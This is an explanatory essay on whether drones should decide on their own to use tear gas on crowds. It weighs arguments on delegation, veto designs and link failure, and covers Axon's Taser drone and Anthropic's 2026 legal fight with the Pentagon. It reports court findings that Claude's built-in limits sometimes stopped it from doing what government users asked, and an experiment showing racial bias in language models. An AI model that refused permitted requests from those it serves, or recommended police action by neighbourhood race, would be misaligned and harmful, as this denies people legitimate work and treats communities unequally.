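The word "lethal" may exclude fewer weapons than it seems to, because the experts' 2025 draft included weapons used only to injure. It is still unclear whether a drone that only releases CS tear gas would count, since the gas normally causes temporary irritation. A government could also argue that tear gas belongs under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows police to use it for riot control.

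The gas drones that police have used so far would fall outside the treaty for a simpler reason. Wherever reports describe how the drones work, a person releases the gas. Even a treaty with the widest possible scope would not have prevented the use of gas in Chandigarh. It would affect such drones only if police began to let software choose the targets.

A protocol limited to war could still affect police indirectly. For example, the convention's protocol on blinding lasers forbids members to transfer such weapons to anyone. If a new protocol contained a similar rule for autonomous weapons that target people, manufacturers would find it harder to sell them to foreign police. But a government could build its own, or claim that the police model was a different product.

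Without a rule of this kind, an army might have to keep a person in control of a drone that attacks enemy soldiers, while police in the same country could let a drone gas a crowd on its own unless a court found that this violated human rights. Legislators can prevent this before 2028, as Illinois did by adding irritants to a list of weapons that police may not put on a drone.

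## Arguments for and against letting machines decide on force

Legislators deciding whether to forbid such drones face the question of whether it would be wrong to let a machine decide to use force on people even if it made no more mistakes than a police officer. Some critics object only because today's software makes too many errors, a problem that better software would fix, while others would object even if the machine never made a mistake.

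### Restraint without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the best-known case for letting machines decide on force. Fear, anger or a desire for revenge sometimes leads soldiers to kill people they should have spared. A robot has no such emotions and does not need to protect itself, so it can wait before it fires. It could also combine data from more kinds of sensors than a person can follow. Arkin concludes that using such a robot would save civilian lives if it wrongly killed fewer people than soldiers do. He does not claim that existing machines are this good, and he has supported a moratorium until they are.

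Arkin also designed software, which he calls an ethical governor, to hold a robot to this standard. It checks every attack that the robot's other software proposes against a list of prohibitions, such as firing on a hospital, and a list of obligations that come from its orders:

fire = at least one obligation applies AND no prohibition applies

The robot holds its fire when an attack is neither forbidden nor required. This rule is simple, but to follow it the robot must still recognise places it must not attack, such as a hospital.

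Arkin compares robots with frightened soldiers, but the person who releases gas from a drone usually stands out of range of thrown stones. According to an essay on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, moving a robot's operator away from the scene removes the pressure to shoot first. Remote control therefore provides much of the restraint Arkin wants while a person still decides. An operator who has just watched a stone hit a colleague may still be angry and want to punish someone. A machine would not feel that anger, but it would also lack the pity that may stop an officer from gassing a crowd with children in it.

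### The same rule for everyone

Two officers may respond differently to the same shove, and the same officer may respond differently at the end of a long shift or because of the race of the person who did it. A program applies the same rule every time. If police should treat similar cases alike, the program seems fairer.

Peter Asaro, a professor at the New School in New York who campaigns against autonomous weapons, questions this in *Will #BlackLivesMatter to RoboCop?*, which considers how automation might affect racial discrimination in police violence. He notes that many people believe technology is politically neutral. Developers choose the examples a program learns from, and those examples can contain old prejudices. Two of the language models in the doorbell-camera experiment, for example, less often recommended calling the police in whiter neighbourhoods.

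Consistency can also spread a mistake. An officer who takes a raised banner for a throwing arm may gas one march, while a faulty program could repeat the error on every drone that runs it. But a police force can test a program on thousands of videos and correct it before using it again, which is much harder to do with an officer's prejudices. Consistency is therefore a good reason to test software and compare its answers with those of officers, but it does not show that the software's rule is right.

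### Speed

A mob can kill someone within minutes. An operator needs time to notice the attack, understand it and approve the use of gas, while software could do all this in about a second. If someone would die because of that delay, the software should be allowed to release the gas without waiting for approval. Navies accept similar reasoning for guns that shoot down incoming missiles.

The comparison with missiles is weak because tear gas works slowly. Suppose the operator takes 15 seconds longer to decide than the software. The grenade takes about four seconds to burst, and the gas takes another 20 to 60 seconds to work, so the attackers feel it after about 24 to 64 seconds if the software decides and 39 to 79 seconds if a person does. The time saved still matters, because 15 seconds of kicks to the head could be fatal. But an operator who is already watching the right screen could save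 most of that time too.

The gas also reaches the victim, who may be lying on the ground unable to leave. It might drive the attackers away or blind the people trying to pull them off him.

### Keeping officers out of danger

*Policing Police Robots*, an article in the UCLA Law Review's online edition, explains that robots that could use force on people might keep officers out of volatile situations. Suspects might also suffer fewer injuries if robots made arrests and searches safer. Police have good reason to send a robot if it can achieve the same lawful aim with less danger to everyone.

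However, this supports remote control, not a machine that decides alone. In 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a robot that a person controlled. A commentator for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, saw no legal difference between detonating that bomb and a sniper pulling a trigger, but he thought that killing by remote control still raised ethical problems.

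Keeping officers out of danger can weaken the case for force. In Stanford CIS's *A New York Lawmaker Wants to Ban Police Use of Armed Robots*, Asaro observes that officers almost always justify lethal force as self-defence, and that a robot has no right to self-defence. If stones can hit only a drone, police have less reason to gas the people throwing them. This argument does not settle whether to use force when someone else is in danger, because police may also use force to protect others.

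### Dignity and the duty to protect

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer, was the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions from 2010 to 2016. He based his human rights argument on the duties of police to protect the public, use no more force than a situation requires, and help people who are hurt. In the University of Pretoria's *A drone is not a cop*, he says that even a remotely controlled armed drone can hardly "use the minimum force required by the circumstances" or "assist those who need help". He thought the problem was worse when an onboard computer decides on the force. In his earlier *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, he asked the UN Human Rights Council to stay involved with autonomous weapons and urged countries to bring their laws on police force up to international standards.

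His argument from dignity is that a person has a right to have another human being consider whether to harm them. A machine matches data about the person to a rule and cannot understand what it is doing to them, so, he argues, letting it decide wrongs them even when a good officer would have made the same decision.

An officer who shoots in a panic has not considered anyone's dignity either, and people disagree about whether a right to human consideration should outweigh a lower risk of injury. The dignity argument also seems weaker for gas than for killing, because someone who coughs for half an hour can complain afterwards and get an answer from a person. The police also have a duty to protect people who are being beaten, whose dignity matters too, and this can count in favour of using a machine.

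Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher who wants to ban autonomous weapons, concedes in *Robots and Respect* that the case for calling them evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed. He still finds it strong enough to support a ban. His paper is about war, but the objection to deciding by category whom to use force against is stronger at a protest, because police have to justify force against each person.

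### Reading surrender and intent

In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, Asaro (2016) asks researchers to stop designing robots that use violent force on people, because he doubts that designers can build in the judgement this requires. Police may use force only against certain threats, and to recognise one they often have to work out what a person intends. Designers could teach a robot that raised hands mean surrender, but it would also need to know whether the person had understood an order, was able to obey it and still posed a danger.

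At a protest, a machine that judged surrender by posture alone would make mistakes. Protesters may raise their hands while chanting a slogan, without surrendering, and someone whom police have told to lie down may stay standing because there is no room on the ground.

Asaro's argument is mainly an objection to what machines can do, so it could weaken as they improve. Human officers also misread gestures, sometimes fatally. A fair comparison would give officers and software the same scenes and count the mistakes of each. In the test of who attacked whom, ordinary people did far better than the best model. Software would have to close that gap before the argument weakened much.

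### Who answers for a mistake?

Sparrow's earlier and better-known argument, from 2007, is that someone must be able to answer for each wrongful death in war. If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, the obvious candidates are the programmers, the commander and the machine. But the programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could make such choices, the commander did not choose the victim and could not have predicted the choice, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sparrow concludes that using the weapon is unethical because it leaves a "responsibility gap".

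The argument depends on what "autonomous" means. Arkin, in *A roboticist's perspective on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, distinguishes the philosopher's use of the word, which implies free will, from the roboticist's, in which people delegate a decision to a machine they have programmed. In the roboticist's sense, people can be held responsible for delegating the decision. For example, an officer who sets a drone to gas anyone who throws an object has risked other people's safety, even without knowing who will be harmed.

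A legislature could also name the responsible person in advance, for example by making the police chief liable for every automatic release. That would settle who pays compensation. It would be less clear that the chief deserved blame if he or she had tested the drone carefully and followed every rule.

An opinion piece in the New Statesman argues that many police killings of Black Americans resulted from a complete misjudgement of the situation, and that the officers repeatedly faced no discipline or prosecution. A fair comparison between machines and police should therefore include officers who make terrible mistakes and escape blame. But even in those cases, there is a person whom a prosecutor could have charged and a decision a court could have examined. The failure to punish officers needs fixing, and it is a poor reason to add a weapon that makes blame harder to assign.

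### Force that costs the user less

Another worry is that drones, whether remotely piloted or autonomous, will probably lead police to use force more often. Risk, effort and the sight of people suffering all discourage police from using force, and a drone reduces all three for the person using it.

Asaro fears that a rare hostage rescue by an armed robot could justify its routine use, as he argues happened with American SWAT teams. Police created these heavily armed units for bank robberies and armed riots, but they now mostly serve drug warrants, up to 60,000 times a year. In the ACLU's *See What Armed Domestic Drones Look Like*, the lawyer Catherine Crump adds that a drone operator lacks an on-scene officer's "immediate sense of what's at stake".

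The opposite could happen if police expect more scrutiny. In Mic's *Police Robots Could Save Black Lives and Blue Lives*, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that police have a strong incentive to use robots properly because they want to avoid killing the wrong person with one. She also warns that fear of technology can distort people's judgement of an incident. The incentive to use robots properly may fade when armed robots become ordinary, and it may be weaker for tear gas, which attracts less attention than a killing.

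Whether using gas more often is worse depends on what it replaces. It may save lives when police would otherwise have fired bullets, but it harms people for little benefit when they would otherwise have waited ten minutes. Police have found new uses for SWAT teams, but nobody has published the counts needed to show whether the same is true of gas drones.

The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, proposes a model rule that would forbid police to put a weapon on a robot for use against a person, to use a robot in a way likely to injure someone, or to threaten anyone with it. Because the rule covers robots under human control, it would also ban a gas drone like the one in Chandigarh. The drawback is that police could not use such a drone even when it was the mildest effective option.

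### A machine that may only hold back

Machines need not have the same power to start force as to stop it. The Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott have proposed weapons that recognise protected people and symbols, such as a red cross or a surrender, and refuse to attack them. A police version would keep the prohibitions in Arkin's governor but replace the obligations with a person's order:

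release = a person orders it AND no prohibition applies

The argument for letting software block a gas drop but not order one is that officers have other options if it wrongly blocks a drop, but nobody can take back gas that it wrongly releases. Because a person still orders every use of force, this arrangement also largely avoids the responsibility gap and much of Heyns's objection.

Letting software refuse an operator's command to release gas also creates problems. The operator may check less carefully, trusting the software to catch mistakes, which is a form of automation bias. A rule against gassing bystanders would block nearly every drop into a crowd, because crowds nearly always include bystanders. Police would then either give up the gas or switch off the rule. A wrong refusal can also be serious if gas was the only way to save someone, so the police force would have to decide beforehand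 whether an officer may override the software.

### Limits on place, time and type of force

Many supporters of a treaty would allow some autonomous weapons within limits. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots want to prohibit certain systems and regulate others, and the ICRC's proposals include limits on where and how long a weapon may operate. These limits are meant to let a commander foresee what the weapon will do.

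These limits suit a patch of open sea better than a city square. A person walking at an ordinary pace crosses a 100-metre square in just over a minute. If an officer authorises a drone to use gas there for ten minutes, everyone there at the start could have left and been replaced by others before the time is up. A 30-second limit would be safer, but an officer who can renew it that often could probably approve each drop instead.

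Limiting the type of force a machine can use without approval seems more promising at first. A machine might sound a siren or turn on a spotlight by itself, while a person controls anything that injures. General Comment 37 sets the limit at lethal force, which would let machines release gas without approval. But gas is hard to confine to one person, so a rule that lets machines give only harmless warnings and leaves physical force to people would suit crowds better.

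*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, a thesis chapter from Leiden University, accepts that autonomous weapons could comply with the rules on fighting in armed conflict. It argues that humans should nevertheless decide wherever complex values conflict, because leaving such decisions to machines would violate human dignity. Deciding whether to gas a crowd to save one man plainly involves such a conflict.

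### A human veto

Supporters of a human on the loop hope to combine the machine's speed with a person's judgement, but a busy supervisor can easily miss a warning.

Engineers also have to decide what the drone does when its supervisor doesn't respond. In one design, the drone releases the gas if it receives no objection. In another, it releases the gas only while the supervisor holds down a button, much as some trains brake if the driver lets go of a control. Both designs give the supervisor a veto, but if the supervisor faints or the radio stops working, the first drone still releases the gas and the second does not.

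### When the link fails

Suppose a dozen people at the edge of a protest knock a man down and start kicking him. A drone carrying one tear gas grenade hovers 30 metres above. Its operator sees the attack and calls for help, but the nearest officers are four minutes away. Then the link between the operator and the drone fails. About 200 other people are standing where the gas would spread.

| Position | What the drone does without its link | Main danger |
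|---|---|---|
| Full delegation, with Arkin's governor | Drops the gas if its software finds an obligation and no prohibition | It has misread the scene |
| A person approves each use | Keeps the gas | The man dies before officers arrive |
| The machine may only hold back | Keeps the gas; if the operator had already ordered the drop, it may carry out the order or cancel it | The man dies, or the drone carries out an outdated order |
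| Limits on place, time and type | Drops the gas if an officer had authorised it there for that period | The crowd has changed |
| Veto, with silence as consent | Drops the gas | Nobody can stop it |
| Veto, with a button the supervisor must hold | Keeps the gas | The man dies before officers arrive |
| No weapons on police robots | Has no gas to drop | The man dies before officers arrive |

Someone who judges only by consequences can work out how sure the drone would need to be. Let p be the probability that it has understood the scene, and s the probability that the gas would then save a life that would otherwise be lost. Let L be the harm of one death and H the harm the gas does to everyone it reaches. Releasing the gas is better when

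p × s × L > H, or p > H ÷ (s × L)

Suppose that gassing this crowd is a twentieth as bad as a death, and that the gas would save one man in five. The drone should then act only if p is above 0.05 ÷ 0.2, or 25 per cent. The example detector that was right in 78 per cent of its alarms would pass this test, but the one that was right in 7 per cent would not. If gas would save only one man in 25, the threshold rises to 125 per cent, so even a perfect detector could not justify dropping the gas. These numbers are invented. Nobody seems to have measured how often gas stops a beating, and without that figure it is impossible to tell whether a more accurate detector would justify using it.

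In this case the operator saw the attack, so p is high when the picture freezes. It then falls, because the attackers may run off and others may kneel around the man to help him. From above, helpers bending over him could look much like the attack. An order the operator gave two seconds before the failure is therefore much better grounds for a drop than a decision the software makes two minutes after it.

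Heyns's dignity argument would forbid the software's decision even if the odds were good, which would be hard to defend to the man's family. But supporters of delegation need a rule for every link failure, not only this one. Links are especially likely to fail over large crowds, as the Los Angeles police suspected when they blamed mobile phones for a crash. If a drone could act alone whenever it lost its link, anyone with a jammer could remove its human supervision. A police force could also blame a fault for a release it would have struggled to justify.

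Without releasing gas, the drone can still sound a siren, light up the attackers, play a recorded warning and keep filming, and engineers can give it a second radio link on another frequency. These measures might not save the man, but they would not injure the 200 people around him. On present evidence, withholding the gas is the better rule, with a possible exception for an order the operator gave moments before the failure. Better detectors and evidence that gas stops beatings would weaken the case for this rule, except for people who share Heyns's view of dignity.

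### Axon's Taser drone

Manufacturers and their advisers sometimes set limits before the law does. In June 2022, shortly after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the American company Axon announced plans for a drone to stop school shootings, armed with the company's Taser electric stun weapon. Axon said that people would decide when to use force, so the dispute was over whether to arm a drone at all.

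A few weeks before the announcement, most of Axon's ethics board had advised against even a limited police trial of a Taser drone. After the announcement, nine of the board's twelve members resigned. They objected to the constant surveillance the plan would bring and doubted that it would stop mass shootings. Axon paused the project, and Techdirt's *Company That Turned ‘Excited Delirium’ Into A Thing* (2022) says the resignations forced it to reconsider, at least for the moment.

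Axon does not appear to have said since then whether it has abandoned the Taser drone or resumed work on it. It has invested heavily in unarmed police drones. In November 2026 Axon announced that it would put another $1.2 billion into Skydio, the maker of the X10, and raise its stake by about 20 percentage points. The deal also makes Axon the only distributor of Skydio drones to police in the United States and Canada (Roebuck, 2026, *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police*). Skydio has more than 1,500 public safety customers.

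Axon presents the investment as a way to reach emergencies sooner and calm dangerous situations, and its announcement gives no sign of a plan to arm Skydio's aircraft. But a company that sells both Tasers and drones to the same police departments could combine them fairly easily. The 2022 resignations stopped one project for a time, but they could not bind Axon's later managers or its competitors.

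### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, concerned a general AI model, Claude, not a particular weapon. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

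Anthropic's chief executive gave different reasons for the two bans, on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called partially autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital, and wrote that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. He objected that today's AI is too unreliable to power fully autonomous weapons and that proper safeguards do not exist yet. He described mass domestic surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, because AI could combine scattered records of people's movements and web browsing into a picture of anyone's life. Better technology could therefore remove his objection to the weapons, but would make the surveillance more powerful.

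Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell dismissed the controversy as a fake narrative. In remarks quoted by Common Dreams, he said the department wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes" and would not let any company dictate its operational decisions. Anthropic replied that the latest contract wording had made "virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026).

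On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply chain risk. Days earlier, Hegseth had also threatened to use a law that could force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the two threats contradictory because, he said, one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential.

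Supporters of the Department of War make a serious argument that elected leaders and the officials under them should decide how the country fights, because they answer to the public for it and a company does not. In America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the lawyer Joel Thayer says a company may decline the government's business but cannot expect to keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, agrees that military decisions belong to the military and says his two exceptions cover broad kinds of use, not particular operations. That distinction is reasonable in principle, but a ban on a kind of weapon can still limit a commander in a particular battle.

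A supplier may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and the buyer may choose another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, and the department announced a deal with OpenAI on the day of the president's order. The lawsuits concern whether the government could also punish Anthropic for refusing.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and she permanently blocked one designation of the company as a supply chain risk (MeriTalk, *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, ruling under a different law, upheld a separate designation by two votes to one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

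The judges also differed on how much control Anthropic had over Claude. Lin found that the restrictions on military use existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model. The appeals court's majority noted that limits built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin's order discusses one such incident, in which a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version.

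At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, called the model "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic cited much the same concern against putting Claude in autonomous weapons, while Katsas saw it as a reason to let the department exclude Claude altogether.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured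 the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the designation it upheld in September keeps Claude out of Defense Department work.
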